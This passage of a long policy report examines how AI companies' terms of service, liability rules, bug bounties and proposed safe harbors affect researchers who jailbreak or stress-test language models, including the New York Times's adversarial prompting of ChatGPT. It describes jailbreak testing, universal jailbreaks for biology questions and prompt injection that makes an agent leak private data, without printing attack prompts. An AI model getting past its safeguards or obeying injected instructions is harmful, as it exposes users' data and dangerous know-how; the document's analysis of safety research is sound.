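The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of making customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive wouldn't change that practice or help the restaurant owner, who lost a business. A woman whose photo Grok altered would need to show medically recognized psychological harm, so humiliation alone wouldn't be enough.

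There will also be delays, because EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and it generally can't bind a private company until they do. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky. It is less clear when a chatbot counts as a new product if its maker updates it every few weeks.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased some claims that fall outside the product rules, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left in an interview titled *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the directive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who wants to revive it: "If a phone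 charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

#### British consumers

UK law reaches some of the same results through different rules. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A British court could also refuse to enforce an indemnity against a consumer if it was unfair, and an indemnity covering every use of a service might well be. An arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer for claims of up to £5,000. Consumers can generally sue a foreign company in their home courts if it does business in the UK.

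The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and no contract can exclude that liability. But it is doubtful whether the Act covers software that isn't part of a physical object, so a person in London injured by a delivery robot has a fairly clear claim, while someone injured by following a chatbot's advice may have to prove negligence.

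#### American bills and statutes

US courts are more willing to enforce these terms, although most states won't let a company use them to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and many also exclude gross negligence. Congress has occasionally voided particular clauses, such as those that stop customers from posting bad reviews.

In July 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced S. 2367, a bill that would let people sue AI companies for misusing their data. For those claims it would void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers but, as Newman and Sawicki observe, not damage caps. A user could therefore sue under the new law and still face a term that limits the award to $100.

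Some states regulate the product itself, which avoids the question of what anyone agreed to. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect on August 1, 2026. xAI sued to block the ban and has twice failed to get a temporary order, most recently on September 4, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

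### Making deliberate abusers pay

Newman and Sawicki, who criticize indemnities, concede that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user deliberately evades guardrails meant to prevent infringement. The case for making the user pay is stronger when someone fakes sexual images of a child than when someone copies a cartoon character. If the abuser doesn't pay, other people do. For example, a company with 100,000 subscribers could recover the $1.16 million left over from the restaurant case by charging each of them $11.60.

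The usual indemnity clause covers innocent users as well as abusers. A fairer one would cover only users who knowingly bypassed a safeguard to do harm, and would make them pay only in proportion to their fault. It would probably still cover the South Carolina man, if the allegations against him are true, but it would not cover someone who got an infringing logo by accident.

Under this clause, the subscriber in the restaurant case would owe $700,000 instead of $1.2 million, but the company would still collect only the $40,000 the subscriber has. The clause would cost the company money only when the user can pay. If a business with $2 million had made the photo, the company would bear $500,000 instead of nothing, which would give it a reason to repair the safeguard.

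## What the clauses do to good-faith research

Testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to get past it, so a tester deliberately does what an anti-manipulation clause forbids, often more times than an abuser would. A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot will write scam emails may have to ask for 500 and count how many it provides, while a fraudster may need only one convincing email.

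The researcher and the fraudster differ in purpose, but Anthropic's guardrail rule makes no allowance for that. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing even puts the researcher at a disadvantage, because it doesn't apply to the fraudster, who isn't testing anything. The fraudster does break OpenAI's rules on fraud and perhaps on circumvention.

### From the first prompt to the published paper

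Suppose a doctoral student runs the scam-email test without asking the company first. The risks at each stage are roughly these:

- Testing. Under OpenAI's policies, the student may be in breach from the first message. Under Anthropic's, the breach of the guardrail rule begins when the student deliberately gets around a refusal. Nobody is likely to have noticed yet.
- Being flagged. The company's software detects hundreds of requests for fraudulent emails from one account, with nothing to show why. If the company sends a warning, the student can stop with half the data, or carry on and make the breach look more deliberate.
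- Losing the account. A ban ends the study and any other work that relies on the account. Anthropic can also put a whole organization on hold, so one student's test could interrupt everyone in the laboratory.
- Publishing. The paper describes the breach in detail under the student's own name. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers had no clear guidance on how much to publish.
- Facing a legal threat. The company could allege breach of contract or, less plausibly, unlawful access under the CFAA. It would probably win very little, but the student may need a lawyer just to answer the first letter.

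The clauses probably deter researchers more than abusers, because researchers have more to lose. A student who is banned could lose months of work, while a fraudster can replace a free account in a few minutes. Bans deter businesses more than people with throwaway accounts for the same reason. Longpre and colleagues worry that honest researchers stay away from the flaws that malicious users exploit.

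Independent and early-career researchers probably have the most to fear. A professor at a large university can ask its lawyers for help and may know someone at the company who can restore an account. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting into its access programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. A freelance tester has no employer to vouch for them, and a doctoral student with a deadline may be better off choosing a safer topic than risking a long appeal.

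### Seven developers in early 2024

The fullest comparison of how companies treated such researchers is now almost three years old. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published a review of seven developers and their main AI systems. They checked whether each company offered:

- a public API;
- deeper access to the model than its final answers;
- an access program for researchers;
- a bug bounty for security flaws;
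- protection from legal action;
- an explanation of how it enforced its rules;
- reasons when it blocked a request;
- a way to appeal.

None of the seven offered comprehensive protection. The table shows the results most relevant to someone testing safeguards, along with the researcher suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew of.

| Developer | Protection from legal action | Openness about enforcement | Appeals process | Known suspensions of researchers |
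|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and academic safety research from January 2024 | Described its process | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None | Gave some reasons | No | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Described its process | No | Yes |
| Inflection | None | Gave some reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | Neither | No | No |
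| Midjourney | None | Neither | Yes | Yes, the most |
| Cohere | None, but its policy allowed stress testing | Neither | No | No |

The protection for security research covered traditional problems such as getting into someone else's account, but not jailbreaks or tests of whether a model would produce hate speech. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the protection was least reliable when a finding embarrassed the company. OpenAI added academic safety research to its protection after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the protection's scope ambiguous.

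Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offered researchers no legal protection but had the most permissive usage policy. It allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers immediately reported any harmful output and used that output only to document the results. A company could evidently permit this kind of testing without dropping its other rules.

Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had done or whether they got their accounts back.

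#### The artist who tested Midjourney

The paper's one suspension case concerns Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, tested whether the generator would reproduce copyrighted images. He and Gary Marcus reported in January 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation.

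The company also gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts was difficult because it blocked credit cards and email addresses. These measures would be a sensible way to keep out an abuser who returns under a new name, but they keep out a critic just as well.

Midjourney had also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a penalty for research into copying. On its face the clause is about infringement, but it could also cover researchers, because testing a model for copying requires producing copies. Longpre and colleagues also point out that Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

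#### What has changed since

The clearest changes by late 2026 are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic and Google now let users appeal, which they apparently didn't in early 2024, though Anthropic doesn't report how many successful appeals came from researchers. OpenAI's safety bug bounty and partner exemptions, and Anthropic's verification programs, also give some testers a way to test with permission.

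The rules have not become more permissive. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing was in place less than two years after it extended legal protection to academic safety research. So researchers with a company's approval have more options than they had in 2024, but working without it still breaks the rules.

Inflection is now largely irrelevant to the comparison because its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff moved to Microsoft two weeks after the paper came out.

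### Researchers who use models as tools

Many researchers have no interest in jailbreaks and only want a model to help them study something else. Davidson and colleagues compared five providers and found that the terms left these researchers uncertain too, particularly in three fields.

OpenAI prohibited predicting whether a person would commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues think this would prevent security researchers from using OpenAI's models to look for online signs that someone is about to turn to violence. That reading may be too strict, since such a study might rely on what people write rather than on their traits, but "profiling" could cover writing too. OpenAI also required its approval for national security work, and Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. A university project with military funding might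 therefore have to use another company's model.

Social scientists often use software to infer what people feel or think from what they post. Anthropic banned techniques for inferring a person's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI banned classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, and inferring their emotions at work or in education. A study of whether lonely people write differently online could break both companies' rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover a study that measures the mood of a million posts and reports nothing about any one author.

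Psychologists have a different problem, because their experiments often involve deceiving participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restricted passing off a chatbot as a human, which a psychologist may need to do to find out whether people can tell the difference. Anthropic also banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions, but that clause is about products and services, so it may not cover a laboratory experiment.

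These researchers can usually switch to a different model, perhaps one they run themselves. That doesn't help if the model is what they want to study. Davidson and colleagues mention early trials of AI in job and police interviews, which outsiders should evaluate but can't with some companies' models. A project can also become a breach halfway through if a company changes its terms, and by then the researchers may have promised results to a funder. Davidson and colleagues think checking every project against every company's current terms would be more work than universities and funders can sustain.

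They studied only documents and recommend interviewing the researchers affected. Their findings therefore show where a careful reader of the terms would hesitate. Many researchers presumably carry on without reading the terms.

### OpenAI and *The New York Times*

In one prominent case, an AI company used its terms to discredit a test that had produced evidence against it. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. Exhibit J of the lawsuit contained more than 100 pages of examples in which a model had reproduced passages from the newspaper. The Times said it got these results by giving the model the first few words or sentences of an article.

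In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It began its motion by alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) reported. According to OpenAI, this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use".

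The Times called OpenAI's accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). It also complained that OpenAI was accusing it of wrongdoing for "detecting OpenAI's theft of The Times's own copyrighted content", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

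Longpre and colleagues overstate when they write that OpenAI tried to have the New York Times's suit dismissed because of the alleged hacking. OpenAI used the word "hack" but did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted. OpenAI also didn't cite its terms as grounds for dismissal. Its listed grounds were that some claims were too old, that the Times hadn't shown OpenAI knew of specific infringements, and that other claims were legally flawed.

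#### What the court made of it

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on the motion to dismiss in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He let the Times pursue its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, citing Exhibit J in support. He didn't discuss OpenAI's terms of use in that part of the opinion. Because he was only deciding whether to dismiss claims, he didn't need to settle how the Times had obtained its examples.

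Stein did consider whether a plaintiff's own test can prove that other people infringe. In a 1998 case about collections of court opinions, the publisher West lost partly because the only person it could show making copies was its own lawyer. Stein thought the Times had a stronger case because it also alleged that ChatGPT's users had obtained copyrighted text and that news outlets had reported this. A test can prove that a product can do something without proving that anyone uses it that way, which limits the test's value as evidence whether or not the company's terms allow the test.

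The Times dropped that claim against OpenAI in June 2026 for an unrelated reason, the standard of intent that the Supreme Court set for such claims in *Cox v. Sony*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August, Stein refused to let the newspaper add a new version of the claim against Microsoft, according to the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

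#### OpenAI's own adversarial test

OpenAI still calls the Times's prompting "a clear misuse of our products" on its web page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In March 2026 it asked for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

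The company made its best argument in September, in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), where it contended that its models almost never copy the plaintiffs' articles in practice. It described three kinds of test:

| Test | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news plaintiffs' articles | 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012% |
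| The same expert sent more than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts about 19 articles | ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the Times and other publishers sent over 250 million prompts, some to models that aren't public | Models reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles |

OpenAI calls such prompting "extreme" and says that no ordinary user would think of it. It has a point, because how often a model copies articles in normal use is a different question from whether someone can make it do so. But its own expert had to use adversarial prompts to test whether someone could. OpenAI's point would also hold equally well if its terms allowed anyone to run these tests. The court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion by the start of November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

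The Times was collecting evidence for its own lawsuit and could afford lawyers to answer the accusation, so it isn't a typical good-faith researcher. A doctoral student would find it much harder to recover from a public accusation of hacking, even one that never led to a legal claim.

### Why companies don't simply exempt researchers

Anyone can claim to be a researcher. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking, and 50 of them belong to real researchers. If 2% of the other 9,950 users lie about doing research, the company receives 199 false claims and 50 true ones. It would have to check each claim, and a careful fraudster could invent a plausible project. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell the two groups apart at a reasonable cost, but they think companies can do it.

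The tests can also do harm. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon now has the explanation. If the tester publishes the method before the company has fixed the flaw, anyone else can use it too. Some outputs, such as certain sexual images, are illegal to produce in some places, even in a test the company has authorized. These are good reasons to limit how people test and publish, but they don't justify a ban on counting how often a model refuses.

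Companies can also point out that the rules have not stopped jailbreak research. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 studies of weaknesses in released models, most of them from 2023 and early 2024, and several of the paper's authors had worked on such studies. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. No AI company appears to have sued a researcher for testing its model.

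This is reassuring about the risk of a lawsuit, but published studies don't show who decided against similar research or who kept quiet about a suspension. Lax enforcement also doesn't help a cautious researcher much, since the company can become stricter without changing its terms.

### How much research the rules prevent

No survey or interview study appears to have measured how much AI safety research the terms deter. The evidence for this chilling effect is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from the informal conversations among researchers that Longpre and colleagues summarized. Besides the fear of suspension, they reported that:

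- many researchers waited for someone else to go first and then copied what that person had done;
- some might choose milder topics, testing text rather than more disturbing images, for example;
- some delayed publishing their most sensitive findings or shared them with only a few people.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was skewed, because they spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research. The sample left out people whom the terms had deterred completely, so the conversations may understate the problem. But the authors were campaigning for better protection, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to talk to them.

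Researchers' choice of models gives some indirect evidence of how much the risk of a ban affects their work. Most of the testing that Longpre and colleagues knew of involved OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download Llama models and test them without risking an account. But researchers also like downloadable models because they can examine the models' internals and because the models stay the same during a study. OpenAI's models were popular even though the company could ban testers, which suggests that the risk of a ban was only one of several considerations.

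The closest thing to a count of deterred researchers comes from the study of social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article reporting that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. They had an obvious reason to fear this, since X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research that summer. AI researchers have faced no comparable lawsuit, so fewer of them may have stopped their work.

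Researchers could use a survey to find out whether the clauses deter good-faith testing, but they would have to reach people who planned a test and then dropped it, including those who have left the field. They would also have to ask about other reasons for dropping it. A student who never tested a chatbot may have been afraid of losing an account, but may equally have run out of money or waited months for a reply from an access program.

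## Safe harbors and other protection for researchers

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend or ban their accounts for that testing. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account.

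### What each side would promise

The proposal includes model wording for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, the company would:

- not threaten or sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and reporting flaws;
- treat their research as authorized under the CFAA and make no claim under the anti-circumvention rule;
- waive any term that forbids the research, but only for that research;
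- make it known that a researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues.

The waiver matters most for anti-manipulation clauses. The ban on jailbreaking would stay in force for everyone else, so the company wouldn't have to rewrite its usage policy.

The technical safe harbor is a weaker promise. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, presumably because software will sometimes flag the wrong people. If it did penalize a good-faith researcher, it would have to restore the account. It also couldn't limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

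Both promises would cover tests for any behavior that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has opened to testing;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming other users;
- stop if a test exposes someone else's data, report it at once and delete every copy.

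### The model from software security

People who look for security holes in software faced legal threats long before chatbots existed. In 2000 a music industry group challenged the public to remove hidden marks that it planned to put in recordings. A team led by Edward Felten at Princeton succeeded but gave up the prize money, because accepting it would have meant keeping the method secret. Before the team presented a paper on the work in 2001, the industry warned that the researchers could face action under the anti-circumvention rule. They withdrew the paper and presented it four months later, after the industry had backed down.

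Many organizations have since published vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. Most of these organizations also promise not to sue people who comply. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action "for accidental or good faith violations of this policy". It also won't give a researcher's name to another affected company without written permission. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, lists General Motors, the US Postal Service and the UK Ministry of Defence among those that offer a safe harbor.

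Safe harbors also benefit the organizations that offer them. A flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may tell nobody or post the details anonymously.

A fixed confidentiality period suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw within 90 days, but OpenAI explained in its 2024 bounty rules that safety problems in models are not separate bugs "that can be directly fixed". The period could therefore end while the jailbreak still works. A researcher could then publish how often it succeeded and withhold the exact prompts, though this would make the result harder for others to check.

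### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that the company is not the sole judge of good faith. If the company sued, a court would examine the researcher's conduct and decide whether the safe harbor applied. They take this approach from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues to protect research on social media, which sets conditions for the research but doesn't restrict who may do it. A fraudster would gain little from such a safe harbor, because using a jailbreak to commit fraud would break its conditions.

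A court would decide too late to save a researcher's account, so the technical safe harbor needs a faster procedure. One option is for an independent body, such as a university or nonprofit, to approve its own researchers in advance, give them API keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could choose only a few partners or leave out their toughest critics. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners.

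The alternative is to let the company act first and have someone independent review its decision. The most detailed version of the proposal combines this with registration:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, API key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to cover.
2. If the company's software flags an account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
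3. If there is one, staff check that the account belongs to a recognized research institution and that the violations match the plan. They also look for signs that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing too early.
4. If everything is in order but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and give its reasons to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
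5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

The requirement for a recognized institution would exclude some good researchers. Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney repeatedly suspended, helped write the proposal but would probably not meet this requirement. He could still benefit from the legal safe harbor, but it wouldn't have protected his accounts.

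### A student finds a dangerous jailbreak

Suppose a graduate student registers a plan on March 1 to test whether a chatbot will explain how to make poisons. Under the proposal, the case might go like this:

- March 12: A jailbreak works, and the model begins to give dangerous instructions. The student stops as soon as there is enough to prove the flaw.
- March 13: The student reports the jailbreak through the platform used for the registration, so the company can connect the two.
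- March 14: Staff review the flagged account. The topic matches the plan, but the output worries them, so they suspend the account and write to the student's supervisor. The student appeals the same day.
- April 13: The reviewer, who has had 30 days, finds that the student followed the rules. The company restores the account.
- June 11: The 90 days are over and the student can publish the findings. The paper should leave out the instructions for making poisons, and probably also the prompts if they still work.

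The student has lost a month of a three-month project even though the system worked. The company might avoid some suspensions by phoning the supervisor first.

The proposal's list of duties has no rule for when the student should stop. Anthropic has one for ordinary security research, which forbids exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. A safe harbor for dangerous topics should probably include the same limit, since getting a model to produce part of a dangerous recipe can be enough to prove the flaw.

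If the student hadn't registered, the company could have suspended the account at once, but it couldn't have sued over research that followed the rules. A student who posted the jailbreak online on March 12 would have lost both protections. If the test had produced sexual images of children, no company could have promised that the student wouldn't be prosecuted, because these safe harbors cover only civil claims. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, protect it by law.

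#### Could an attacker register too?

In the earlier example of 10,000 flagged accounts, 50 users truthfully said they were researchers and 199 lied. Suppose checks on institutions and supervisors stop 95% of the liars but also exclude 10 researchers who have no institution. The company would then exempt 40 researchers and about 10 liars.

Even with one impostor in every five exempt accounts, the company can watch 50 accounts closely, and it knows which topics each is supposed to cover. Most attackers would be better off not registering, because an impostor has to provide a name and a plan that someone may check, while a throwaway account requires neither.

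For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, even one impostor could be too many, so a company might reasonably insist on approving those tests itself. Longpre and colleagues think the benefits of their proposal outweigh the risk of misuse, but say the trade-off needs more empirical study.

### Bug bounties that leave out jailbreaks

No company appears to have adopted the whole proposal. The companies have expanded their bug bounties since 2024, but the public bounties still exclude most jailbreaks.

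Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty, under a policy dated May 2026, but asks people who encounter one to email enough detail to reproduce it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company excludes red teaming of its models but also welcomes reports of jailbreaks. Its usage policy, however, forbids people to look for such flaws without permission.

Anthropic's legal safe harbor covers people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities under these policies. The student with the poison jailbreak would probably not qualify, since the policies exclude that kind of test. Anthropic might well be grateful for the report, but it hasn't promised the student anything.

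OpenAI pays for reports of some safety flaws through the bounty program it launched in March 2026. For example, it rewards testers who show that prompt injection can make another person's AI agent leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy, but not for getting a model to use rude language.

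A company can protect research without paying for it. In July 2024, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but extended its legal safe harbor to research on "model issues" that followed its rules. Those rules took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements in any conflict. Giving such rules precedence is a simple way to exempt researchers from a ban without changing the usage policy.

### Bounties for invited testers

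Both companies pay for some jailbreaks, but only from people they have accepted. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. Anthropic gives participants free access to a model so they can try to get past its filters and obtain detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biology questions. OpenAI later extended the program to GPT-5.6. It asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

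Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement too. Participants may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Felten's team gave up its prize to avoid this kind of restriction.

Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that can extract information about biological weapons. Even after Anthropic fixes it, the jailbreak might still work on another company's model or suggest a variation that gets past the fix. But the agreement has no time limit comparable to the proposal's 90 days, and Anthropic decides what the public may learn about its own failures. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

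The companies also choose who takes part. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of outside red teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Such programs can find serious flaws before criminals do. They're less useful for checking a company's claims about its safeguards, because the company can decline to invite critics.

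### Permission to use a model for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for people who do security work. Since October 2026 it has had three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days |
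| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks on computer systems, to test them | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

Despite its name, the "Red Team" program lets people use Claude to test other systems, not Claude itself. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and a verified tester would need separate authorization to jailbreak Claude. OpenAI's exemptions for approved partners could in principle cover tests of its own models, but OpenAI grants them case by case.

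The program does weaken the argument that companies can't tell researchers from attackers at a reasonable cost. An independent researcher can apply for Defense access with a government ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic could presumably set up a similar process for people who want to test its safeguards. Most of them would need only a promise that Anthropic wouldn't close their accounts, not a special version of the model.

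Verification isn't a safe harbor, though, because Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't mention an independent reviewer.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that does so promises to:

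- treat good-faith AI research as authorized;
- refrain from legal action;
- give researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service;
- support them if someone else makes a claim over authorized research.

This is close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, and the company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to refer to common standards, but it doesn't provide an independent judge. Its guidance also doesn't mention a promise to keep a researcher's account open.

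A company can adopt HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and still exclude jailbreaks from its program, because adoption doesn't change which systems and flaws are in scope. New HackerOne programs include the older safe harbor for software research by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, but the public record of its policy from May 2026 doesn't show that it had adopted either.

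The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a company that built a homework tutor on Claude adopts the safe harbor, and a researcher jailbreaks the tutor. The company has promised not to sue, but Anthropic hasn't, and Anthropic could still act against the account the tutor uses to access Claude. The company should therefore get Anthropic's permission before inviting anyone to attack its product.

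### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, but a report to a bug bounty program usually reaches only the company that runs it. Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. A student reporting to five companies might have to fill out five forms and follow five sets of rules, with different standards for what counts as good faith.

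*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, proposed a shared system with three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard form to record which systems a flaw affects, how to reproduce it and how serious it might be. They would also follow common rules for testing.
- Companies would run programs that accept reports of a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and would protect the people who send them.
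- A coordination center would pass each report to the companies and other organizations that need to know.

Software security has had centers that take reports of flaws since 1988, when the US government funded one at Carnegie Mellon University after a program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. A similar center for AI flaws could help researchers whose reports a company ignores, because someone outside the company would know when the report arrived.

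The center would also collect working jailbreaks in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by sending the exact prompts only to companies whose models they affect and by keeping the most dangerous ones out of its general database.

The companies' secrecy rules could also keep researchers from warning other developers about shared flaws. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty are not allowed to disclose a jailbreak outside the program without Anthropic's consent. Read literally, this rule would prevent a participant from warning OpenAI that the same trick works on ChatGPT. In its public bug bounty policy, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. It could easily add the same sentence to the agreement for invited testers.

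### A standard addendum for universities

After comparing five companies' terms, Davidson and colleagues proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research, including work on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight. They suggest basing it on the licenses universities already have for commercial software and datasets.

The addendum would mainly help researchers who use models as tools. A psychologist could check one document before having a chatbot pose as a human, instead of comparing the rules of five companies. Universities have some bargaining power because they buy AI subscriptions for thousands of people, and they could ask for the addendum when they renew their contracts.

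The one-paragraph proposal leaves open who would provide the oversight. University ethics boards mostly protect human participants, and in the US they generally don't review studies that have none. A board could therefore approve the psychologist's experiment but have no procedure for a jailbreak test that involves only a student and a chatbot. Freelance researchers may not have a board.

The schemes differ most in who decides and in whether the tester can publish:

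| Scheme | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Who decides whether a tester qualifies? | When can the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 safe harbor proposal | Yes | An independent body or reviewer; for lawsuits, a court | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | No, but it accepts reports of them | Anthropic | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | Universal ones, on biological threats | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |
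| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal ones, on biology questions | OpenAI | Subject to a non-disclosure agreement |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | If the company includes them | The company and the tester, by common standards | Depends on the program |
| The "Research Use" addendum | Possibly, with ethical oversight | Not specified | Not specified |

### Can a company take its promise back?

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it wants. Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time, though the old version still covers flaws already reported. A student in the middle of a six-month study has no assurance that the current policy will cover flaws they haven't yet reported.

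HackerOne forbids companies to withdraw its safe harbor retroactively, so research that met the conditions at the time remains protected. Once a company turns on the AI version, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. The company therefore can't quickly reverse its decision after an embarrassing report, though it can still choose to leave after deliberation.

Researchers also have some protection in ordinary law. US courts can hold a company to a promise if someone reasonably relied on it, and published permission to test a system makes it hard for the company to claim later that the access was unauthorized. But a researcher might have to go through a lawsuit to prove this, which is what a safe harbor should prevent. Only legislation could bind companies that never made a promise.

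### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Calling something research doesn't make it good faith, and the department gave the example of someone who looks for flaws in devices in order to extort their owners.

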